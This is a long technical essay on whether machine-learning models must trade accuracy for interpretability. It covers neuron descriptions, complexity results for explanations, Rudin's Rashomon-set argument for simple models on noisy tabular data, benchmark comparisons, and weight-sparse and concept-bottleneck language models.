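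In a more technical follow-up to Cammarata's essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though this test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They also found some neurons that really are polysemantic.

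Some researchers doubt the new view. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work inside. Both sides could be largely right, since someone can know what most neurons respond to but not how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer. The toy model still shows that superposition is possible and can lower error, but it probably explains less of the opacity of real networks than researchers thought in 2022.

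### Some questions take too long to answer

Even if every part of a model is readable, some questions about it may be impractical to answer. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved results about three such questions, for models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. Suppose a model labels a patient "high risk". We might ask:

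- What is the smallest number of inputs we would have to change to get "low risk"?
- What is the smallest set of this patient's inputs that guarantees "high risk", whatever the other inputs are?
- If we fix some inputs, how many ways of filling in the rest give "high risk"?

They compared linear models with a cut-off, multilayer neural networks, and a kind of decision diagram. The diagram is like a decision tree whose branches can rejoin, and no path through it tests the same input twice.

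| Question | Linear model | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest guarantee | P | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Counting | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

A computer can solve a problem in P in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which is usually practical. For an NP-complete problem, we can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a fast method that finds one in every case, and most researchers believe no such method exists. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, which is at least as hard as determining whether any exist. For a $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem, even checking a proposed answer seems to be hard.

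The fewest input changes that would alter a linear model's prediction are easy to find. Suppose the model adds 3 points for low blood pressure, 2 for old age, 1 for fever and 1 for confusion, and labels anyone with 4 or more points high-risk. A patient with all four has 7 points. We remove the largest contributions first. Removing low blood pressure leaves 4 points, which is still high-risk, and removing old age as well leaves 2, so two changes are needed.

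In a network, the effect of changing one input can depend on all the others, so this shortcut fails. The smallest guarantee is even harder to find, because we have to check that no combination of the other inputs changes the output. With 63 yes-or-no inputs, there are about $9\times10^{18}$ possible patients. A computer that tested a billion per second would take almost 300 years to test them all.

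These are worst cases, and a program may answer the same questions quickly for a particular network. The results also measure time relative to the size of the model, and a decision diagram equivalent to a network might have to be enormous. The complexity classes are the same for networks that predict badly, so the difficulty doesn't come from accuracy. Simple models also lose some of their advantage if we restrict explanations to realistic inputs to avoid the imaginary patients that caused trouble for SHAP. *Hard to Explain* (2024) shows that if we use a neural network to determine which inputs are realistic, questions about a linear model can become as hard as questions about that network.

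### Domains without a short description

The reasons so far are about models, but the domain itself may also be too complicated for a short explanation.

A counting argument shows that some rules have no short description. There are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ ways to answer ten yes-or-no questions, and a rule assigns a yes-or-no output to each, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible rules. Fewer than $2^{1000}$ descriptions are shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one rule in 16 million has a description that short, even though a full list of a rule's outputs takes only 1,024 bits. If the rules found in nature were a random sample of all possible rules, almost none would have a simple explanation.

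Physics has succeeded because some of nature has a short description, such as the laws of motion. The argument doesn't establish where a given domain lies between those laws and a random list, which has no short description. A domain may also have a short description that nobody has found.

A model of some domains has to be large, but it doesn't have to be opaque. No formula predicts who wrote the fourth Gospel, for example, so a language model that answers such questions has to store a huge number of facts. An encyclopaedia also has to store a huge number of facts, and people can read any entry they like.

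Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues more pessimistically that as models grow, explanations describe what they did less accurately. People can absorb only so much information, so an explanation of a larger model has to leave more out. This seems right if most of the model matters for each prediction. If a prediction depends on a small part of the model, the explanation only has to cover that part, and Sarkar doesn't measure how large it usually is.

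Sarkar also gives the example of three bodies attracting each other by gravity. The equations are short, but no general formula gives the bodies' future positions, so we have to calculate them step by step. Here we have a good domain explanation but still can't shorten the prediction. However, a domain that is too complicated to handle at one level of detail may be much simpler at another. Sarkar's example is a fluid, which contains an unmanageable number of molecules, but equations that ignore molecules describe many flows well.

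### Does opacity rise with accuracy?

Olah has suggested that gains in accuracy do not always make models harder to understand, which would mean that these causes do not all grow stronger as models improve. Hubinger (2019) describes the pattern as a curve in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, but warns that the post is Hubinger's own interpretation.

The curve starts high because simple models such as linear regression are easy to understand. It falls as models become more complex, because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. It rises again as stronger models learn cleaner concepts. Olah's example was InceptionV1, which was more interpretable than AlexNet, an earlier and less accurate image network. The curve falls again somewhere around human-level performance, as models learn concepts that are precise but unfamiliar to people.

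Cammarata's experiments support the recovery but not Olah's reason for the dip. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with design changes that engineers had since introduced to help deep layers learn, and 99–100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. The new design stayed broadly interpretable over a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but not confused ones. The original neurons were apparently hard to interpret because of the network's design, not because it lacked capacity. However, the experiments cover only one family of image networks, and someone still had to judge which neurons were interpretable.

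The evidence is harder to interpret for language models. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, far below the 90% in the 2026 audit. But the tools improved along with the models, so we can't tell how much of the change is due to cleaner concepts.

Clean neurons also don't make a whole model easy to follow. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open language models of different sizes. For each token (a word or part of a word), the test kept only the most active neurons and allowed the loss to rise by 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

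| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

At ten seconds per neuron, a person would need 33 days without sleep to look at every neuron the largest Gemma model uses for one token. The study counted the neurons that matter but didn't measure how readable they are, and an explanation could group many of them together. Still, it suggests that a model's parts can become clearer while the whole becomes harder to follow, which a single curve can't show.

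Hubinger thought that the final fall might happen only because the reader is human, and that people working with AI systems might keep up. The agents that wrote neuron descriptions for Tigges and colleagues are an early example of such help. But a person still has to understand the result. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), the physicist Mario Krenn expects that computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand, though AI tools might help break them into manageable pieces.

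There is some evidence that people can learn unfamiliar concepts from a model. Been Kim of Google DeepMind had chess grandmasters study puzzles that illustrated ideas from AlphaZero, the company's chess system. The grandmasters got better at solving the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had grasped at least part of the reasoning. It is hard to tell how much they understood, and chess players have the advantage of being able to test a new idea on the board.

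## The trade-off on noisy tabular data

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the most developed case against the trade-off in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The paper calls the trade-off a myth, but this case covers only structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age, blood pressure or past arrests. Rudin argues that when such data is well prepared, neural networks, boosted trees and random forests often predict no better than much simpler models.

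### Rudin's argument

One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary model that the US justice system uses widely in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 inputs. According to Rudin, a model with three rules is just as accurate at predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
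3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. A program called CORELS learned these rules from data. Rudin adds that standard machine-learning methods don't do noticeably better than interpretable ones on this problem either, so the case for interpretable models doesn't depend on COMPAS being a good model. The short model is also harder to use wrongly because it needs fewer answers. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers contain at least one error.

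Rudin's other main example is a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City, with records that included dispatchers' typed notes and cable data more than a century old. On a fixed version of the dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But engineers could read the simple models, and their comments exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about it. Correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did, so Rudin concludes that explainability can improve predictive performance instead of reducing it. This is good evidence for using readable models during development, but weaker evidence for choosing one as the final model, because someone could have trained an opaque model on the corrected data too.

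In 2025 Rudin restated the argument using a distinction between noisy and noise-free problems. In a noise-free problem, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph, the inputs determine the answer. In a noisy problem, two cases with identical inputs can turn out differently. For example, two people may leave prison with the same age and record, and only one of them is arrested again. Neural networks have made their huge gains in vision and language, which Rudin counts as noise-free. She thinks they can't make such gains on noisy problems because those problems have too many good models.

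### Counting good models

Let $\mathcal F$ be a class of models, such as all decision trees with up to seven levels of questions, and let $\hat L(f)$ be the error of model $f$ on the training data. If $\hat f$ is the model with the lowest error, the Rashomon set contains every model within a chosen margin $\theta$ of it:

$$\hat R_{\text{set}}(\mathcal F,\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}.$$

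The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set:

$$\hat R_{\text{ratio}}(\mathcal F,\theta)=\frac{|\hat R_{\text{set}}(\mathcal F,\theta)|}{|\mathcal F|}.$$

If the best tree is wrong on 20% of cases and $\theta$ is 0.01, the set contains every tree that is wrong on at most 21%.

Breiman named the Rashomon effect after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. He argued against the statisticians of his day that if many different models fit the data equally well, a good fit doesn't show that a model describes nature. Rudin uses the same effect to dispute Breiman's claim that accurate models have to be complex. If a great many models are almost as good as the best one, some of them may be simple enough to read.

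### From noise to a simple model

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why noisy data should produce many good models. They mostly study yes-or-no outcomes, and they represent noise by flipping each recorded outcome with probability $\rho$, which is below one half. A model with error $L$ on the original labels then has an error of

$$L_\rho=(1-\rho)L+\rho(1-L)=\rho+(1-2\rho)L$$

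on the noisy ones. With $\rho=0.2$, a model that was wrong 10% of the time is now wrong 26% of the time, and one that was wrong 14% of the time is wrong 28.4% of the time. The gap between them has shrunk from 4 points to 2.4.

The argument from there has four steps.

1. **Noise raises the variance of the loss.** The loss on each case is 0 or 1, so its variance is the error rate times one minus the error rate. For the better model this rises from $0.10\times0.90=0.09$ to $0.26\times0.74\approx0.19$.
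2. **Higher variance makes the training error a worse guide to new cases.** Semenova and colleagues prove an upper limit on the difference between the two, and its main term grows with the square root of the variance. In the example that term grows by about 46%. On four real datasets, the gap between training and held-out accuracy widened as they added noise.
3. **The analyst notices the gap and chooses a simpler class of models.** When the researchers let held-out data pick the depth of a tree, it picked shallower trees as the noise increased.
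4. **A larger share of the simpler class is nearly optimal.** Each extra level of questions multiplies the bad trees faster than the good ones. On 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as the researchers allowed deeper trees or linear models with more inputs.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that the analyst already has a simpler model by the third step. The fourth step makes it more likely that an even simpler model exists among the many that remain.

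Noise also enlarges the set of nearly optimal models directly, without any action by the analyst. It shrinks the differences between models' error rates, so a margin of one point on noisy labels admits every model within $1/(1-2\rho)$ points of the best on the original labels, or 1.67 points if $\rho=0.2$. When Semenova and colleagues added up to 25% label noise to 12 datasets, the number of nearly optimal trees rose on average.

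Whether the newly admitted models are really as good depends on the source of the noise. If clerks recorded some outcomes wrongly, a model that looks one point worse on the recorded outcomes may be 1.67 points worse at predicting the true ones. One point is the full difference if the outcomes themselves are random, because there are then no truer outcomes to predict.

The formula for $L_\rho$ also shows that random flips shrink the gaps between models without changing their order, so with unlimited data the best model stays the same, however complex it is. Noise favours simple models only because real datasets are finite. A hospital chain with fifty million records could still gain a little from a complex model.

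### What the theorems assume

The last step of the argument, from many good models to a simple one, comes from an earlier paper, Semenova, Rudin and Parr's *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), which considers a simple class of models inside a complex one. Its first theorem assumes that the simple class contains at least one nearly optimal model. Under that assumption, we can search the simple class alone and find a model almost as good as the best complex one.

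A second theorem gives conditions that make this likely, treating the simple class as a random draw from the complex one. If there are 100,000 simple models and at least 0.0053% of the complex models are good, the chance of success is at least 99%. The measured ratios are far smaller. In trees with seven levels, even the ratios that Semenova and colleagues call large are around $10^{-37}$%. They suggest that a random draw may resemble how some simple classes are spread through complex ones, but they admit that the example is artificial, because nobody would choose a simple class at random. The theorem's percentages are therefore illustrative and unsuitable for checking a real dataset.

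Instead of a random draw, their third theorem assumes that the loss changes smoothly as the model changes and that every good complex model has a simple one close to it. A large Rashomon set then contains several good simple models. This result depends mostly on the second assumption. A tree can approximate any smooth curve with steps, but a close approximation may take thousands of leaves.

Semenova and colleagues also ran five kinds of model, from logistic regression to boosted trees, on 38 datasets. Wherever the Rashomon ratio was large, the five scored within about 5% of one another. This suggests a quick test. If several very different methods do equally well, it is probably worth searching for a simple model. But 5% is a loose standard, since people often argue about differences of one or two points. Some datasets with little noise, such as one on votes, also had large ratios, so noise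 can't be the only cause.

In the 2023 results, the proof of the fourth step covers only full trees on yes-or-no inputs, where every leaf of every good tree has a clear majority and some inputs are nearly useless. The third step is an assumption about how analysts behave. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that experiments support the link between noise and the size of the Rashomon set more than theorems do.

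A year later, Boner, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, worked out how much simpler the models get. Suppose a program minimises the error plus a penalty $\lambda R(f)$, where $R(f)$ measures complexity, such as the number of leaves in a tree. On noisy labels it minimises

$$\rho+(1-2\rho)L(f)+\lambda R(f),$$

which has the same solution as minimising

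$$L(f)+\frac{\lambda}{1-2\rho}R(f)$$

on the original labels. Noise therefore acts like a higher penalty. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra leaf normally has to reduce the error by one point to be worth adding. With $\rho=0.2$ it has to reduce the original error by 1.67 points, and with $\rho=0.4$ by 5 points.

The result holds for any class of models, but it assumes uniform random label flips, a loss that counts mistakes, and a penalty chosen in advance. It describes the average over possible noisy datasets, not any particular one. When the chosen model becomes simpler, its error on the original labels goes up. The theorem shows that noise makes complexity less worthwhile, but it does not show that complexity never helps.

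### The models that the claim needs

Rudin thinks Breiman saw a trade-off partly because his idea of a simple model was too narrow. It seems to have included only linear models and the decision trees that his own method, CART, could grow. A linear model, for example, has to change the predicted risk of arrest by the same amount for each year of age, even though the real risk falls and then levels off.

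A generalised additive model can follow that curve. To fit one, a program writes each input's curve as a weighted sum of fixed functions, $f_j(x_j)=\sum_p c_p b_p(x_j)$, and chooses the weights that best fit the data, with a penalty for wiggly curves.

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model that builds its curves from small decision trees. The training algorithm starts with a constant prediction and cycles through the inputs one at a time. At each step it fits a small tree to the remaining errors, using only the current input, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the prediction. After thousands of steps, it sums each input's trees into one curve. It can then add heat maps for the pairs of inputs that interact most. The readable pneumonia model used an early version of this method.

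Optimal sparse trees address a weakness of CART, which picks one question at a time and doesn't look ahead. Suppose it is safe to take both of two drugs or neither, but dangerous to take just one, and half of the patients take each drug regardless of the other. Knowing whether a patient takes one of the drugs doesn't help predict danger, so CART has no reason to start with that question, even though asking about both drugs would predict it perfectly. Programs such as GOSDT search over whole trees for the one that minimizes error plus a penalty for each leaf, and discard groups of trees once they can prove that none of them could be the best.

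### Readable models against each other

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares readable models on 216 real datasets. The ranking was clear on the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number. EBMs came first, symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was close behind, and linear models were near the bottom. The leading methods kept their places when they were tested on cases from a quarter of the outcome's range that was missing from the training data.

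On the 79 yes-or-no datasets, EBMs performed slightly better than the other methods, most of which were hard to tell apart. The tree results count somewhat against Rudin's criticism of Breiman. GOSDT produced much smaller trees than the ordinary greedy method, but they predicted slightly worse and took about 100 times as long to train. Better optimisation seems to improve the readability of trees more than their accuracy.

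The benchmark shows that the choice of readable model greatly affects accuracy when predicting numbers, and that comparing a neural network only with linear regression would exaggerate the accuracy lost by using a readable model. It can't measure the trade-off itself because it included no opaque models.

### Readable models against opaque ones

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2026) reviews 143 papers that tested both kinds of model on a total of 430 datasets. The papers reported that the neural network did better on 27% of the datasets and the additive model on 19%. For most of the rest, they gave no clear verdict. Doohan and colleagues also analysed the reported scores and found that neither kind of model was consistently better. In older papers, networks tended to do better on large datasets and additive models on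 small ones, but these differences had faded by about 2017.

The review mostly covered small neural networks trained on small datasets. The median dataset had 1,400 rows and seven inputs. Where papers reported network size, the median was 21 parameters, and most networks had one hidden layer. Differences between papers also accounted for at least three quarters of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, so the teams' methods or data may have mattered more than the type of model. The review is good evidence that small neural networks have no reliable advantage on small tables, but it provides little evidence about boosted trees or large modern networks.

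A smaller comparison shows how much the answer can vary between datasets. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) tested several models, including XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on seven datasets. They scored each model by macro F1, which rewards finding the members of each class without false alarms and counts all classes equally. A perfect score is 1.

| What the data predict | Logistic regression | Single tree | XGBoost |
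|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
| Customers leaving | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Rating of a car | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |
| Type of forest | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Phase of a gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

Logistic regression comes within four points of XGBoost on the first three datasets but falls far behind on the last three. This roughly fits Rudin's distinction, since income and credit risk depend on many things missing from the data, while fixed rules produced the car ratings without noise. But low-noise data don't always require an opaque model. On the car data, a single tree closes most of the gap, because a tree can represent rules much better than a weighted sum can. The remaining gaps on the forest and gesture data are large, at 10 and 19 points. An EBM might close part of them,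 but Elhadri and colleagues didn't test one.

They tested their own neural network, which describes its internal features with short rules. It almost matches XGBoost on the gesture data. On the forest data, however, a prediction uses 115 active features on average, and the method can't find a rule for every feature, so a person would struggle to read them as a reason for the prediction.

An additive model leaves out interactions between inputs, and we can measure how much this loses. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove that if the inputs are independent, the best additive summary of a model is the sum of its average curves, one per input. The share of the model's variance that this sum misses is then due entirely to interactions.

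We can check this on the four groups from the SHAP example, where the predicted risks were 2%, 10%, 6% and 30%, with an average of 12%. Being 80 or over adds 6 points to the average and being younger subtracts 6, while low blood pressure adds 8 and normal pressure subtracts 8. For older patients with low blood pressure, the sum is 26%, 4 points below the predicted 30%. The sums for the other three groups are also off by 4 points. The separate inputs contribute $6^2+8^2=100$ to the variance and their interaction contributes $4^2=16$, so the additive summary captures $100/116$, or about 86%, of the variance. A single heat map of predicted risk by age and blood pressure would show the rest.

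This result also weakens the case for explaining an opaque model with one curve per input. Under the same assumption of independent inputs, those curves leave out exactly as much of the model as an additive approximation would. But real inputs are rarely independent, and on Selbæk and Hammer's 13 real datasets, additive explanations could often capture more of the model than the calculated share, which was supposed to be their upper limit.

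### Tabular foundation models

Since Rudin's 2019 paper, a new kind of opaque model has become a serious competitor on tabular data. Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and its successors, are large neural networks trained in advance to predict from tables in general. Given the labelled rows of a new dataset and an unlabelled row, they predict the missing label without further training.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) describes a model with explicit weights that is intended to perform similarly. The method first fits a linear model to the predictions of a foundation model, TabICLv2. For each new case, it uses the foundation model's internal representation to find similar training rows, then fits a second linear model to the first one's errors on those rows. It adds the two linear models together,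 so the final prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs.

Across 386 tests on classification datasets, this method scored 1.1 percentage points below TabICLv2 on average. It beat CatBoost, another strong program for boosted trees, in 266 of the tests. So the final step of a very accurate prediction can be linear with little loss of accuracy. The rest is still opaque, because the foundation model supplies the targets and determines which rows count as similar. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the weights don't explain how it does this. An EBM has no foundation model to draw on and uses the same curves for every case, so we shouldn't assume that it would also come within 1.1 points. These results seem to weaken Rudin's view that neural networks can't do much on noisy tables, although the average mixes datasets with very different amounts of noise.

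### Objections

Outcomes can look noisy partly because inputs are missing. A patient's survival may look random given only age and blood pressure, but much less random given a chest X-ray as well. Adding the X-ray could bring the trade-off back, because an additive model can't do much with raw pixels. Semenova and colleagues partly answer this objection by pointing out that some missing inputs don't exist yet when someone has to decide, such as whether a prisoner will find a job after release. Their mathematics also allows the amount of noise to vary with the inputs, so it can treat outcomes as random whatever the reason. This defends the argument for a given set of columns, but doesn't show that those are the best columns to use. A hospital that can choose its inputs has to compare the readable model on the old table with an opaque one on the richer data.

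Another problem is that the theorems are about simplicity, which isn't the same as readability. The 2022 paper measures the complexity of a class by how many different patterns its models can fit, so a weighted sum of a few meaningless quantities can count as simple. The best reply is that we can choose which simple class to apply the theorems to, such as trees with ten leaves or scorecards with small whole numbers. The later result by Boner and colleagues applies directly to the number of leaves. But we still have to check that the restricted class can approximate good models, and then test whether people understand the result, since Bell and colleagues' participants often misread even a single tree.

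Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, object that the answer depends on the available resources, the domain and the risks. They seem right about resources. Semenova, Rudin and Parr themselves say that an accurate complex model is almost always easier to find than an accurate simple one, and the New York project needed years of work with engineers. A team with a week and no domain experts may well face a trade-off that a better-funded team could avoid. Rudin replies that computers can now find accurate sparse trees within minutes, even for large datasets, which addresses the computing time but not the expert labour. That labour is probably worth paying for when a model will influence thousands of bail decisions.

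The Rashomon effect also makes it harder to get a domain explanation. If many models predict equally well, we can choose a readable one, but we could have chosen another that uses different inputs. This happened with Breiman's hepatitis data, where the logistic regression and the random forest relied on different variables. Rudin accepts the point and recommends using an interpretable model for prediction and studying causes with other methods that don't depend on any single model.

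## What transparency costs large neural networks

Rudin's case for readable models covers noisy, structured data, where noise favours simple models only because datasets are finite. Language models learn from trillions of words, so extra complexity keeps improving them for much longer. Rudin treats language as noise-free, which is only partly true. An opening quotation mark in Python code determines the closing one, but the next word of a novel can't be predicted with certainty. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, fitted curves to the losses of ordinary language models and estimated that unlimited size and data would still leave a loss of about 1.86, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among six equally likely tokens.

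Rudin's argument therefore gives little reason to expect a simple language model that predicts as well as an opaque one. Researchers can instead build a large network whose parts are easier to interpret, and measure how much predictive performance they lose by doing so.

### Removing most of the connections

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Each place in the list is a channel. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the layers between them contain neurons that work on one token at a time. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every neuron connects to every channel, so the network can spread one concept over many channels.

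Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed most of these connections. They trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights in every weight matrix to zero. They gradually lowered the share of weights that could be nonzero, until the sparsest models kept about one in 1,000. Each neuron can then use only a few channels, which discourages superposition.

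To measure how readable the result was, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do it, called a circuit:

1. Give every node a switch. A node is a neuron, or a channel at the point where a layer reads or writes it.
2. To switch a node off, fix it at its average value over the training text, so that it carries no information about the current input.
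3. Train the switches to keep the loss on the task low with as few nodes as possible. The target loss was 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of about 86%.
4. Count the edges, which are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. When the researchers switched off only the circuit for a task, performance on that task collapsed, so the network depended on the circuit.

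One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine edges, determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. In the first layer, one neuron is active for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. A positive signal makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative signal makes a single one more likely.

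Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the tokens so far to measure how deeply the list is nested. Reading the circuit reveals a flaw: extra tokens dilute the average. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. When Gao and colleagues tried long nested lists on the whole network, it failed as expected. Dense models of similar ability failed too, so studying the readable model revealed a weakness in opaque ones.

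The researchers picked these examples partly because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses nine of them, and a full account of those components would have to cover the other 32. The circuits also aren't completely faithful under a stricter test, which lets the switched-off nodes take any value they had on training text instead of their average.

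### What sparsity costs

For a network of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. DARPA's chart showed this trade-off without data. But when Gao and colleagues widened the network and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the circuits got smaller and the predictions got better. A wider network has more places to put the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them. Longer training also improved the predictions, but it generally made the circuits larger.

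The main drawback of the sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a matrix break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply blocks can do about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse networks ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, so they don't expect to build a leading model this way.

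One way around this is to train a sparse network alongside a dense one, with learned translations between the two. In an early test on four-layer networks, changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse network and translating that change into the dense one made the dense network much more likely to produce the other mark. This approach would let people use the efficient dense model and read the sparse one. However, the sparse network is a post-hoc explanation of a different model, so someone has to check that it is faithful.

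### Reading single weights

A circuit explains what some weights do on one task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has a simple role across all the kinds of text a model handles.

They set one weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python functions to describe those places. To test a function $f$, they put the weight back only where $f$ was true and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

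$$\text{recovery}(f)=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}.$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight partly restored. A weight passed if restoring it where $f$ was true repaired at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else repaired at most 25%. $f$ also had to be false at least half the time, because a function that is always true would repair all the damage without explaining anything.

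The function for one weight in OpenAI's sparse model checked whether the current word was "import" or "from". Restoring the weight only at those words repaired all the damage from removing it, and restoring it everywhere else repaired none.

| Model | Weights that passed on one new sample of text | Weights that passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (OpenAI) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
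| Sparse, short stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. The two short-story models share an architecture, so sparsity is the most likely reason for the sixfold difference between them. Still, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model failed the stricter test. Some of these weights may have roles that the functions couldn't express, because the functions used only a few neighbouring tokens as input. For a weight that passes, the function explains when the weight matters but not what it computes.

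### A cheaper kind of sparsity

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, keep the weights dense but make the activations sparse. Before each layer of neurons, their ParityTransformer rewrites the channels as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. A sparse autoencoder does something similar after a model has been trained, but the ParityTransformer's neurons receive only the chosen features, so those features are certainly part of the computation.

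A list of feature directions normally takes a lot of memory, because each feature's direction has one entry per channel. The ParityTransformer calculates the directions as needed. Each feature has a binary number, and each channel has a fixed selection of digit positions. If an even number of the selected digits are 1, the feature's entry for that channel is positive; otherwise it is negative. With 2,048 channels, the overlap between any two directions is at most about 0.045, on a scale where identical directions have an overlap of 1.

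A ParityTransformer with 1.3 billion parameters reached a loss of 2.81 after training on 20 billion tokens, while a dense model of the same size reached 2.83 after 3 billion. Mack and colleagues estimate that their design takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train to a similar loss. But its features identified concepts at least as well as a sparse autoencoder's and were better for steering the model.

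This multiple is far smaller than the 100 to 1,000 times for sparse weights, but less of the network becomes readable. People can see which features are active, though the connections between them are still dense. The multiple might also differ for fully trained models, since 3 billion tokens is very little training data for a model of that size.

### Starting from named concepts

In all these models, someone has to work out what a feature or a circuit means after training. In a concept bottleneck model, people choose and name the concepts before training. The network first estimates these concepts, then computes its answer from those estimates alone. A network for skin cancer might estimate whether a mole has an irregular border and several colours, then add up that evidence to predict whether the mole is cancerous.

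According to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), this strict version often loses accuracy because the network can't use anything missing from the list. Hybrid versions add a side channel for everything else, which restores accuracy but makes the network partly opaque again.

In August 2026, the company Guide Labs presented Steerling-8B, a hybrid model with 8 billion parameters. To make it, Madsen and colleagues first needed concept labels for over a trillion tokens of text. An automated system collected hundreds of millions of tags, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing", and labelled the text with these concepts.

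Just before it chooses a token, a transformer has a final list of channel values, $h$. Steerling splits this into three parts:

$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon.$$

The first part, $\hat k$, is a weighted sum of the directions of the labelled concepts. The second, $\hat u$, is a similar sum for about 100,000 unlabelled concepts that the model finds during training. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left. A token's score is a weighted sum of the channels, so it splits in the same way:

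$$\text{score}(y)=W_y\cdot\hat k+W_y\cdot\hat u+W_y\cdot\varepsilon.$$

Here $W_y$ holds the output weights for token $y$. At most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute at a time, and a user can see exactly how much each one adds to the score.

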